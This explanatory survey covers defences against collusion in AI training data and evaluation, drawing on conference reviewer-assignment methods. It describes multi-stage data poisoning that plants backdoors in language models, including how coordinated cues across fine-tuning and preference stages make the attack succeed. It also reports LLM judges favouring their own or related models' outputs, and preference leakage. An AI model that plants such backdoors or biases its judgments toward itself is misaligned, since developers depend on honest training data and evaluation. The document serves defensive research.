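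Even in that simple setting, the percentage of false labels is a crude measure of harm, because one false label can affect training much more than another. Under DPO with such a policy, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that grows with the difference between the two answers' features. Yang and colleagues use this fact in their robust training methods, which limit the labels that could shift the gradient most.

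So the two kinds of result are compatible. Taking over a policy completely may require an enormous amount of added data, but changing how a model treats one company or one political question is much easier. The results on small, targeted fractions of data are more relevant to the problem of coordinated labelers.

### Corruption at more than one stage

Developers usually train a model on example answers before they train it on preferences, and the two datasets may come from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrupted both datasets to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue.

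Corrupting only the example answers seemed harmless by the end of training, because clean preference training reduced the backdoor behaviour to nearly zero. Corrupting only the reward model's data also had almost no effect. When the researchers corrupted both, the backdoor worked in the larger models they tested but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Larger size had appeared to help in Wu's experiments with random swaps, but a developer cannot assume that a bigger model is safer against every kind of bad data.

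When DPO replaced the reward model, the effects of corruption at the two stages added up, and splitting a fixed amount of corruption between them worked better than using it all at one stage. False preference data was also more effective with DPO than with a reward model. Nika and colleagues' theory suggests the opposite when the target policy is far from the starting model, but it concerns control of the whole policy, whereas a backdoor leaves most behaviour unchanged.

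Coordination made a large difference in the reward-model version. The combined attack used the same cue at both stages. In a simulation of two separate attackers using different cues, the first cue had no measurable effect after training and the second had very little. Clean DPO training between the two corrupted stages suppressed the effect of the first so well that the second could not revive it.

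A developer who tests each dataset separately could therefore approve two that are dangerous together. An attacker could arrange this more easily if the developer bought both from one vendor, since the same people could influence both stages.

### Rewards checked by rule

A developer can train a model on some tasks without preference labels. A program can check a mathematical answer against an answer key, or run code against tests, and give a reward only if the result is correct. Sanderson and colleagues left this kind of training out of their experiments because it has no preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. They note an exception for decentralised training, where untrusted computers generate some of the answers.

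The answer key can still be wrong. Earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from incorrect answers as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data behind one such result and found that at least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers were right. After they removed these, training on only wrong answers gave 8–10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. The loss was about 1.5% with 10% wrong answers and grew steadily as that share rose, so they found no harmless level of error.

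Models differ in how much false training data they tolerate. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models kept improving at mathematics even when many of the training answers were wrong. Llama models on mathematics, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once half the answers were wrong. The researchers link the difference to how much relevant material each model's earlier training included.

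The wrong answers in both studies made models less capable, but neither study tested a coordinated group. Such a group would have fewer opportunities to manipulate answers like these than to manipulate preference data, because an outsider can recalculate a disputed answer and prove it wrong. Outsiders can't do this for questions of taste or values, where developers still depend on labelers and LLM judges.

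## Assigning judges at random

A small coalition can do far more damage if its members choose what they judge. Conferences give reviewers some of this choice by letting them bid on papers. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference with 100 invented papers and language models as reviewers. Rings of two or three reviewers that coordinated their bids were assigned more than twice as many of their target papers as when they bid honestly. They then scored those papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest co-reviewers did.

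Assigning reviewers purely at random would remove this choice, but it would also send papers to people who know nothing about the subject. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to add some randomness while keeping most of the expertise.

### A limit on every pairing

In 2020 Jecmen and colleagues proposed capping the probability that a given reviewer is assigned a given paper. The organisers pick a cap Q, such as 0.5, and solve almost the same linear program as before. The solver now chooses a probability F(r,p) for each reviewer r and paper p, instead of a yes or no. It maximises the sum of S(r,p) × F(r,p) under the usual workload limits, with no F(r,p) above Q.

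In the earlier example, giving Ana the first paper and Ben the second had a total similarity of 1.2, against 1.1 for the reverse. With the cap Q set to 0.7, the solver's best option is to choose the first assignment with probability 0.7 and the reverse with probability 0.3. The expected total is 1.17, or 97.5% of the maximum. The cap also limits the effect of Ben's false bid for his friend's paper, which now raises his chance of getting it from 30% to 70% rather than from zero to 100%.

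The organisers still need one real assignment, and they can't draw each pairing separately, because that might give both reviewers the first paper and leave the second with nobody. Instead, the sampling program changes several probabilities together. It finds a loop of undecided pairings, which in the honest case runs from Ana to the first paper, to Ben, to the second paper and back to Ana. The program can raise Ana's probability for the first paper by 0.3, which makes that pairing certain, and change the other probabilities around the loop by 0.3, alternately down and up, to keep every workload the same. Or it can shift all of them by 0.7 in the opposite directions, which makes it certain that Ben gets the first paper. It takes the first option with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, so Ana's overall chance of getting the first paper is still 70%. At a full-sized conference,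 the program repeats this step until no undecided pairings remain.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on similarity scores reconstructed from ICLR 2018, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. Capping each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 50% kept 90.8% of the best possible total similarity. They then added simulated bids, including those of one dishonest reviewer who wanted a particular paper. Under the standard method, the reviewer with the eighth-best text match for a paper never got it without bidding and always got it by bidding dishonestly. Even the reviewer with the hundredth-best match succeeded more than a quarter of the time. The cap kept every reviewer's chance at or below 50%, though reviewers with very poor matches sometimes did slightly better than before because the cap spreads each paper's assignment chances over more people.

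The guarantee holds however a reviewer cheats, because false bids and misleading publication lists change only the similarity score, and the cap applies whatever the score is. But the method needs enough reviewers. One of the smaller conferences in the tests had 24, so a 10% cap would have given each paper at most 2.4 of the three reviewers it needed.

A cap on the probability of each reviewer-paper pairing is also weak against a group. If four friends of an author each have a 50% chance of reviewing the author's paper, then on average two of its three reviewers will be those friends.

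### Why pairs of suspects are harder

Organisers might therefore want to limit the chance that two suspected partners review the same paper. The table of probabilities doesn't determine this chance, because different lotteries can fit the same table. If two reviewers each have a 50% chance of getting a paper, one lottery could send it to both of them half the time and to neither the other half, while another could always send it to exactly one of them.

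Jecmen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard if organisers can restrict any pair of reviewers on any paper. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof uses one of these, called three-dimensional matching. This puzzle starts with a list of permitted teams, each with one theorist, one experimenter and one project. The goal is to choose teams so that every person and project appears exactly once. In the proof, the people become reviewers and the projects become papers that need two reviews each. A pair of reviewers is forbidden on a paper unless the list permits that team. Any valid reviewer assignment then solves the puzzle.

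The problem becomes manageable when each reviewer belongs to one known group, such as the staff of one employer, and organisers want no two members of a group on the same paper. The linear program must then also require that, for each group and each paper, the members' probabilities add up to at most 1. The sampling step has to keep these totals from exceeding 1. When a loop reaches a paper through one member of a group, it leaves through another member if possible, so one colleague's probability rises as the other's falls. Two colleagues who each have a 50% chance of getting the paper can therefore never both get it. The constraint is necessary because a group whose probabilities add up to 1.2 will average 1.2 reviewers on that paper, so it must sometimes have more than one.

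On the ICLR data, with the 50% cap in place, separating the members of groups of 15 did not reduce similarity any further. With three groups of 811, similarity was still 99.1% of what the cap alone had achieved. The data had no affiliations, so these groups were random. Real colleagues often work on the same subjects, so separating them could reduce similarity more. Organisers also have to know the groups in advance, and people who arrange a bidding pact online may have no visible connection.

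### Perturbed Maximization and its use at NeurIPS

AAAI has used the plain cap in several years, and OpenReview offers it to other conferences. But the plain cap can leave assignments less random than they could be with the same expertise. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two research areas, one with three papers and three reviewers and the other with two of each. Every paper needs one reviewer, and reviewers are equally good for all papers in their own area and useless outside it. The smaller area needs a cap of at least 50% to keep its papers with its own reviewers. In the larger area, each reviewer could have a one-third chance of each paper with no loss of expertise. But the linear program's objective doesn't include this extra randomness, and typical solvers return chances of one half, which makes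 papers in that area easier to target.

The remedy, called Perturbed Maximization, changes the objective to the sum of S(r,p) × f(F(r,p)). The function f gives less credit for each further bit of probability on the same pairing. One choice is

f(x) = x − βx²

With β = 0.1 and a similarity of 1, splitting a paper evenly between two reviewers scores 2 × (0.5 − 0.1 × 0.25), or 0.95. Splitting it evenly among three scores about 0.967, so the program's objective now favors the more even lottery.

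NeurIPS adopted the method in 2024. On the conference's blog, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) reported that the assignment kept 98% of the default method's quality. The number of reviewer–paper pairs with some chance of a match rose from 62,916 to 191,266, and more than half of the matched pairs would differ across three draws. Extra constraints kept the new objective from increasing the number of poor matches. Each setting the team tried took about four hours on a server with 112 processor cores.

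The organisers used randomness cautiously because they wanted to stay close to the default in the first year. They capped a reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at 90%, and the most likely reviewer for a paper had an 86% chance on average. Bids still mattered enough that some reviewers got papers with no textual match to their past work because they had bid "Very High". A dishonest bidder could therefore have had up to a 90% chance of getting a target paper.

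Random assignment also does little to separate people who know one another. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on a synthetic conference with 20,000 papers. With a 90% cap, the plain method kept 99.9% of the default quality and Perturbed Maximization kept 98.0%. Neither greatly changed how often past co-authors reviewed the same paper, and neither reduced the number of 2-cycles. Organisers have to restrict 2-cycles with separate constraints.

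### What randomness costs in review quality

Similarity only predicts how well someone will review a paper, so a 2% or 9% loss of similarity might mean a larger or smaller loss in review quality. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) estimated the plain cap's effect on reviewers' expertise and confidence at two events that had used it. One was a 2021 workshop on privacy research with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a cap of 0.5. The other was AAAI 2022, where the study covered the assignment of 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers under a cap of 0.52.

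Nobody can rerun a conference without the lottery, but the researchers could estimate how its reviews would have turned out, because the lottery sometimes picked the reviewer whom the standard method would have picked. They weighted each review by the probability of that pairing under the standard method divided by its probability in the lottery. A review gets a weight of two if the standard method would certainly have made a pairing that had a 50% chance in the lottery, and a weight of zero if the standard method would never have made the pairing. The estimate is the weighted average of the reviews.

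This doesn't work for pairings that the lottery could not have picked, so the researchers calculated a range of possible results for them under different assumptions. One assumption was that if one reviewer fits a paper better than another on every measure, that reviewer will report at least as much expertise. Among the reviews they could check, this held for 80% of comparisons at the workshop and 76% at AAAI.

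At the workshop, removing the lottery would have left reviewers' average expertise much the same, even though the lottery had greatly reduced similarity. At AAAI, a cap of 0.6 or higher would have raised expertise slightly. To check that their method could detect a bad assignment, the researchers compared the assignments with the highest and lowest total similarity, using only pairings that the AAAI lottery allowed. Estimated expertise was about 3.48 for the highest-similarity assignment and 3.34 for the lowest, on a scale from 0 to 5.

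These estimates are based on reviewers' ratings of their own expertise, which honest reviewers may misjudge and dishonest ones have a reason to exaggerate. The study also did not examine caps below 0.4, and stopping a ring may require a much lower cap.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, calculated how low. Suppose an author has m allies among the reviewers, and each ally's bid for the author's paper succeeds independently with probability π. The probability that at least one ally reviews the paper is then at least

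1 − (1 − π)^m

Let π be the cap on the probability that any one reviewer is assigned to a given paper. In a ring of five, each author has four allies, and π must be at most 2.6% to keep the chance that any of them reviews the author's paper below 10%. For a ring of 20, the limit is 0.55%. The evidence that randomness lowers review quality only slightly therefore comes from caps far too high to keep ring members from reviewing each other's papers.

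### Two other ways to weaken bids

Random display introduces the randomness before bidding. Each reviewer sees a random selection of papers and can bid only on those. AAAI used a similar procedure in 2020. Random display alone doesn't guarantee a limit on a dishonest reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper, because the program can still assign papers that the reviewer never saw. A stricter version assigns reviewers only papers they were shown, so showing each reviewer half of the papers limits that chance to 50%.

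In 2022 Jecmen and colleagues proved that, if reviewers' bids stay the same, the strict version can never achieve a higher expected similarity than a cap at the same level. This is because random display, averaged over all the selections that reviewers might have seen, is a lottery in which no pairing has more than a 50% chance, and the capped linear program already finds the best such lottery. Random display does have a practical advantage, though, because it saves honest reviewers from bidding on papers that a later draw would rule out.

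Bid modelling keeps the assignment deterministic but changes how bids affect it. In *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) trained a regression model on everyone's bids to predict a reviewer's interest in a paper from features such as the text match and shared subject areas. The assignment uses this prediction in place of the bid, so a single odd bid makes little difference. In a synthetic conference that used a standard scoring formula, reviewers who ranked between 16th and 31st for a paper raised their chance of getting it from zero to over 70% by bidding falsely. Under the model, bidding falsely lowered their chances, since someone who bids on only one paper gives the model little evidence of interest in papers like it.

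A coordinated group can still shift the model's predictions, so the researchers added a step that removes a pairing if it ranks highly only because of bids from a few influential reviewers. Organisers have to decide in advance how large a group to guard against. Unlike the plain cap, this approach also assumes that reviewers can't change the features, but *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) notes that reviewers can influence their text match through the publications they list.

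Bid modelling also reduces the influence of honest reviewers. Jecmen and colleagues (2022) compared the papers that 1,000 reviewers would get with honest bids and with no bids. Under bid modelling, most reviewers got the same papers either way. Under a standard method, the two lists differed by a median of two papers, as they would if one paper had replaced another. Reviewers who realise that their bids change nothing may stop bidding, which would leave the model with less data to learn from.

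### From reviewers to labelers

Much labeling work doesn't require labelers to bid on items. If the question is which of two answers is clearer, thousands of people may be about equally qualified, and a developer can assign them at random with almost no loss of expertise. With 1,000 labelers and three labels per item, each labeler has a 0.3% chance of getting any particular item, far below the caps that conferences have set on a reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper.

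Li and colleagues simulated a conference that assigned reviewers at random and one that granted some of their bids. In a pool of 10,000 reviewers, a ring of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion when each paper had four randomly assigned reviewers. When the conference granted 30% of the members' bids for one another's papers, the ring got 71% accepted this way. Under random assignment, a larger pool makes ring members less likely to review one another's papers, but it doesn't protect against a ring whose members can bid for those papers.

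Now suppose that 5% of a large pool of labelers collude, and that a developer draws three labelers for each item and follows the majority. The colluders fill at least two of the three places with probability

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. If labelers choose their own tasks, the colluders can take any item they want.

Colluders who can choose their tasks are limited only by their working time. A million items with three labels each need three million labels, and if everyone does the same amount of work, the colluders supply 150,000. By putting two labels on each item they target, they could get a majority on 75,000 items, compared with 7,250 under random assignment. They could also choose which items to target. If 10,000 of the million items concern one company's products, the colluders could get a majority on all of them with 20,000 labels, but on only about 73 under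 random assignment. Random assignment therefore spreads the harm thinly enough that a small coalition will struggle to reverse what a reward model learns about a narrow topic.

Drawing more labelers helps most when the coalition is small:

| Colluders' share of the pool | Items with a colluding majority, three labelers | Items with a colluding majority, five labelers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
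| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |

Even so, 7,250 captured items in a million could matter if each one affects training, and the coalition's influence is often larger. That count includes only items where colluders can outvote everyone else, but on a contested question a single colluder can also break a tie between two honest labelers. If honest labelers prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, three of them will return a majority for B on 21.6% of items. If 5% of the pool always votes for B, that share rises to 26.1%, so about 45,000 verdicts in a million change. A still wins almost three-quarters of the items, but the reward model learns a weaker preference.

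If developers collect only one label per comparison, no other judges can outvote a colluder. Assigning judges at random would then give the coalition 5% of all comparisons, or 50,000 in a million.

A random draw also stops whoever collects the labels from choosing who judges which item, if they have to accept the result. Liu and colleagues used such choices to change what a scorer learned from honest labelers. Someone else should be able to check the draw, because a collector who could repeat it in secret could keep the result that suited them.

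The 0.7% figure assumes a pool large enough that colluders remain a small share of it. Five colluders among 100 labelers would hold a majority on about 0.6% of items. But if only 20 people can judge legal advice in a particular language, and the same five are among them, they would hold a majority on 14% of those items. The calculation also assumes that each account belongs to a different real person, since someone with ten accounts has ten chances of being picked for each item. Labelers must also accept the items they are assigned, because if they can skip tasks freely, they regain much of the choice that random assignment was supposed to remove.

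On specialist tasks, a developer faces the same trade-off as a conference. The capped linear program could help, with qualifications or past accuracy in place of similarity. A simpler option is the reviewer clustering that Jecmen and colleagues described in 2022. Organisers sort people into groups of m with similar expertise, send each paper to a group and draw a reviewer from it at random, which limits anyone's chance of getting a particular paper to 1 in m. But if each item needs three labels and only 20 people can supply them, a person's average chance of getting a particular item is 15% under every method. Lowering that average would take more qualified people or fewer labels per item.

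## Keeping connected judges apart

Assigning reviewers at random makes it less likely that two colluders review the same paper, but it is as likely to pair two friends as two strangers. Organisers often know something about who is connected to whom, and they can use that to rule out particular assignments or make them less likely.

### Finding the connections

Conferences ask authors and reviewers to declare conflicts of interest, and don't assign reviewers papers by people they have declared conflicts with. People forget or hide old affiliations, and some abuse the system by declaring conflicts with experts they want to avoid. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers of AAAI 2021 handled both problems. The organisers checked by hand anyone who listed an unusual number of conflicts, such as ten or more that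 the other person had not declared in return. One user had declared conflicts with 35 email domains.

The organisers used a public database of computer science publications to find undeclared conflicts. They barred each reviewer from papers by anyone the reviewer had published with in the previous five years, or more than six times ever. They also counted someone as a reviewer's likely supervisor if that person had started publishing at least five years before the reviewer, had at least ten more papers, and had coauthored at least three of the reviewer's first ten. These checks added at least one conflict to 78.8% of submissions.

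Some guesses must have been wrong, but mistakes did little harm because the median paper had about 1,446 reviewers with an adequate match. For the same reason, the organisers could discard all the bids of a reviewer who seemed to be colluding, for example by placing 40% or more of their positive bids on one author's papers.

### Penalties instead of bans

AAAI 2021 penalized most suspicious combinations of reviewers rather than banning them, because banning them all would have left some papers without qualified reviewers. Similarity scores ran from 0 to 1. The program subtracted 0.3 when two people who had published together were assigned to the same paper, 0.2 when they only shared a coauthor, and 0.05 for a 2-cycle in which the reviewers had bid positively on each other's papers. It added 0.1 for each world region represented among a paper's reviewers. The program would therefore separate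 two coauthors unless doing so lowered similarity by more than 0.3.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues later measured what each rule cost on its own, and how much the whole set reduced the combinations the organisers wanted to avoid:

| Rule | Similarity lost | Reduction in unwanted combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate past coauthors | 1.17% | 88.1% |
| Mix geographic regions | 0.85% | 24.1% |
| Avoid mutual-bid 2-cycles | 0.01% | 84.6% |

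Together with a rule about senior reviewers, these constraints lowered the assignment score by 2.04%. Avoiding 2-cycles lowered it so little partly because mutual-bid cycles were rare, with only 42 remaining among 26,916 assignments. The previous year's method, run on the same data, produced just 22 with no penalty, probably because it gave bids less weight.

### Why cycles are hard to ban in theory

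Collusion can also involve more than two people. Ana might review Ben's paper, Ben review Carla's, and Carla review Ana's, forming a 3-cycle. Boehmer, Bredereck and Nichterlein (2022), in *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible*, studied how to assign reviewers without creating any cycles up to a chosen length. In their experiments, standard methods put at least 20% of people and papers in 2-cycles, where two people review each other's papers. This is far more than the organisers of AAAI 2021 found, but they counted only cycles in which both reviewers had bid on each other's papers.

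Finding a cycle-free reviewer assignment is NP-hard even if organisers only want to avoid 2-cycles, each paper has at most two authors, and each person is qualified to review at most three papers. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as an assignment problem. Each true-or-false choice in the puzzle becomes a choice between reviewers, and a contradiction creates a 2-cycle, so any method that could always find a cycle-free assignment when one exists could also solve the puzzle.

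These conferences are difficult because each paper has so few possible reviewers. With enough reviewers, a simple program works. It adds reviewers one at a time, skips anyone who would complete a cycle, and swaps earlier assignments if it gets stuck. Suppose each paper has at most four authors and each person reviews at most five papers. A paper's authors then review at most 20 papers together, and those papers have at most 80 authors. Only those authors could complete a 2-cycle by reviewing the original paper, which leaves plenty of other reviewers at a large conference.

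For 3-cycles, the same count gives up to 1,600 people, more than the 1,446 qualified reviewers of the median AAAI 2021 paper. The simple argument therefore no longer guarantees a solution, although many of the 1,600 would in practice be the same people counted twice. Boehmer and colleagues still found good assignments. For cycles of up to two, three or four people, their fast method lost less than 4% of total similarity, and a slower exact solver lost less than 1%.

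### What AAAI did in 2026 and 2027

AAAI 2026 had to match 22,495 papers with 24,854 reviewers in its first phase. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm, which combines a probability cap and Perturbed Maximization with three further terms. One favours drawing a paper's reviewers from different regions, and another applies a penalty when the probabilities of assigning a paper to a reviewer and to each of their past coauthors add up to more than 1.

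The third term concerns pairs of reviewers who have bid on each other's papers. If their chances of getting those papers are x and y, Cui and colleagues subtract

λ(x + y)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one reviewer has a 50% chance and the other has none, the penalty is 0.25λ. If both have a 50% chance, it is λ, four times as much, so the program has a strong reason not to give both reviewers what they bid for. The final draw also tries to keep past coauthors apart, in the same way that Jecmen and colleagues separated members of one group.

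The first phase took less than 30 minutes to compute and gave these results:

| | Default method | AAAI 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum quality | 100% | 97.2% |
| Mutual-bid 2-cycles | 950 | 0 |
| Pairs of past coauthors on one paper | 1,028 | 158 |
| Regional diversity score | 0.555 | 0.747 |

In a separate test, removing the 2-cycle penalty brought back 197 cycles and improved quality by only 0.1%. Removing the regional reward improved quality by 0.8% but raised the number of coauthor pairs from 115 to 185, almost as much as removing the coauthor penalty itself. People who publish together often work in the same region, so the regional reward also separates some coauthors.

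Nobody knows how many of the 950 cycles involved a deal, so the drop to zero does not show how much collusion the penalty prevented. It may have prevented none, either because all 950 were innocent or because the people colluding found another way to help each other. Bids also continued to have a strong influence on assignments. Of the 16,010 reviewers who bid positively on at least one paper, more than half received only papers they had bid on.

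After the reports of bidding pacts, AAAI replaced the penalty on mutual-bid 2-cycles with a ban for AAAI-27, even where this lowers the similarity between reviewers and their assigned papers. Cycles without mutual bids carry a heavy penalty but remain possible. Organisers may also create a cycle later if they need an emergency reviewer. The programme committee will audit the reviews in all remaining cycles for unusual or unsupported scores, which is sensible because a cycle alone is weak evidence of collusion.

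### What these rules miss

A ban on 2-cycles doesn't prevent the arrangement between Ana, Ben and Carla. Organisers could ban longer cycles too, but colluders don't need a cycle within one conference. A reviewer can help a friend this year and have the favour returned at another conference next year. A reviewer can also take money from an author. After the ICLR leak, outsiders offered some reviewers money.

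The rules also depend on records of who knows whom. Publication databases do not list friendships, online chat groups or duplicate accounts, and colluders who know that coauthorship counts against them can avoid publishing together. Geographic diversity helps because people who live far apart are less likely to know each other, but it helps less against a group that met online.

### Models that judge themselves and their relatives

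In AI training, these rules would stop a model from judging its own outputs, those of closely related models, or those of a model that judges it in return. Even without a secret agreement between models, such judging can distort the scores if the judge consistently prefers familiar text. Several groups have measured this preference.

In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and score their own and one another's answers. Three trained people also rated each of the 5,364 answers, so the researchers could check whether models overrated their own work. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, and they also favoured other models from their own families. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

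Judges can favor their own outputs even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used tasks that a program could check, such as writing without commas or passing a software test. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failed output if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so, although it made few mistakes overall. On medical conversations, where no program could check the answers, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 relative to a panel of other models.

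Barring a model from judging itself can make verdicts less accurate, because the replacement may be a worse judge. In the code test, GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time, compared with 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65% for the largest Qwen model. A developer may have only a few models that can judge difficult work, whereas a conference that excludes one reviewer has hundreds of others.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, without letting any model judge its own answers. Judges from four families of open models made 9,312 comparisons between answers to 194 prompts. A judge might prefer its own family because that family writes better answers, so the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, compared with an average of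 54.4% from the other three judges. Across the four families, support from a family's own judge was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher than the average from the other judges.

The judges also found text from their own family easier to predict. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, which suggests, but does not prove, that familiarity causes much of it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, even outside their own family and after accounting for accuracy.

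*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence. Models judged selections instead of freely written text, which removed differences in style. When judges didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own. But they raised the scores of selections labeled as their own, even when the label was false. Developers should therefore hide the source of an output, but this will not hide a familiar writing style.

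The argument against letting two models judge each other is less direct, since none of these studies trained a pair that way. If model A learns from B's verdicts, its answers will move towards what B prefers. If B then learns from A's verdicts, it is partly learning from its own earlier preferences. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a severe failure in the simplest such loop, where a model trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while only 20% were correct. Judges from other families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so separating related models does not protect against errors that models share across families.

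### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller model, called students, on each set of answers. The same three models then acted as judges and compared the students in pairs.

The study's leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the rival's teacher does. Its win rate with its own teacher is 10 points above the 50% average, or 20% of that average. The leakage score averages this percentage across the two students. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, but close to zero when they were GPT-4o and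 Llama.

Using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the researchers then varied how closely each judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
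| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

The bias was therefore almost as strong when there was an intermediate model between the judge and the student. Being trained on the judge's text mattered much more than sharing its brand name. A rule based only on company or family names would miss some of the strongest connections, while excluding some models that are only weakly connected to the judge.

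The score also depended heavily on the training method, falling to 5.2% when the teachers supplied preference labels for DPO instead of example answers. That is reassuring for developers who use a model only as a labeler, though many models learn from AI-written examples before they learn from preferences. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would not help.

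Developers can at least use unrelated models for training and evaluation. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) takes training labels from a Llama model and reserves a Yi model for evaluation. If the Llama model's preferences distort training, the Yi model is more likely to expose the problem than a second Llama model.

### Can anyone tell which models are related?

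A developer knows how it trained its own models but may know little about a judge from another company. Models also learn from overlapping web data, including text written by other models. Pombal and colleagues consider it an open question how to define and measure relatedness.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the weights of two models and treats the models as independent if they started from different random values, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Such a test would miss the relationship that causes preference leakage. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests that use the order of a model's training data, which developers may not want to disclose. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models' outputs match each other more often than they match those of unrelated models.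 This method works best when one model is a lightly modified copy of the other.

Other methods look for a model's teacher, the model whose answers it learned from. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how much better a model predicts a possible teacher's answers than an earlier version of the same model does. In controlled tests, the method identified the teacher of all 19 student models. Without the earlier version for comparison, it never identified GPT-OSS-120B when that model was the teacher. The tests also assumed that each student had only one teacher, but a commercial model may have learned from several.

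More recent methods need only text from the suspected model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) identified the documented teacher of models descended from DeepSeek-R1, even after other groups had trained them further. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) also identified the teacher of every distilled model they tested. Their method was less reliable on individual texts, naming the right one of five model families 74% of the time when both the subject matter and the model version were new to it.

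Finding a judge's teacher does not show how biased the judge will be. Developers can check more directly by having several judges score the same outputs and looking for one that gives a particular model unusually high scores, as Awuni and colleagues did. They don't need to know anyone's training data to do this. But the check can fail if all the judges learned from the same source, because they may share the bias, and then none will stand out.

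### Spreading labels across vendors and regions

For human labelers, the closest equivalent of an institutional tie is a shared employer. A developer that buys three labels per item could get each one from a different vendor. Suppose the three vendors are the same size and a coalition makes up 5% of all labelers. If labelers were assigned at random, the coalition would hold a majority on about 0.7% of items. Taking one label from each vendor reduces that to zero if all the coalition's members work for the same vendor, because no item can go to two of them. If the coalition has recruited equally at all three vendors, the figure remains 0.7%.

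The rule helps less if an entire vendor is corrupt. On questions where honest labelers always agree, random assignment would give the vendor a majority on 26% of items, and taking one label from each vendor would give it none. But if honest labelers prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time and the corrupt vendor always picks B, the vendor can reverse the preference under either method. B wins 55% of items under random assignment and 51% with one label from each vendor, because B then needs only one of the two honest votes.

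Vendors must also have different workers. AlgorithmWatch described a trade in European accounts, so a worker's stated location is weak evidence of where they are. Labelers in different countries may also honestly disagree about what is polite, offensive or politically fair, so a developer who changes the regional mix to prevent collusion also changes whose values the reward model learns. This matters less when labelers are checking facts.

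## Selection rules that stop judges from helping themselves

Conference reviewers are often authors too. If the conference accepts a fixed number of papers, a reviewer acting alone can help their own paper by marking down a rival's. Keeping friends apart doesn't prevent this. Economists and computer scientists have designed selection rules that remove the incentive, and have proved a good deal about the limits of such rules.

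### Marking down a rival

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, tested whether people use their scores to help themselves. They had 144 participants draw images on a computer and choose an exhibition for each one. In every round, each participant scored three other people's images from 0 to 10 without knowing who had made them. Images with high scores went on display and earned their makers money. Each displayed image earned a fixed sum in one version, while in the other the successful makers divided the reward, so a rival's success could cost a reviewer money.

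When makers had to divide the reward, some reviewers deliberately gave lower scores to people competing for the same exhibition, according to The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. Competitors and non-competitors got similar scores when the reward was fixed, according to Olckers and Walsh's research survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), so harsh reviewing in general can't explain the difference. Judged by the ratings of 620 people outside the game, competition led reviewers to reject many more good images, but the fixed reward let more poor ones through.

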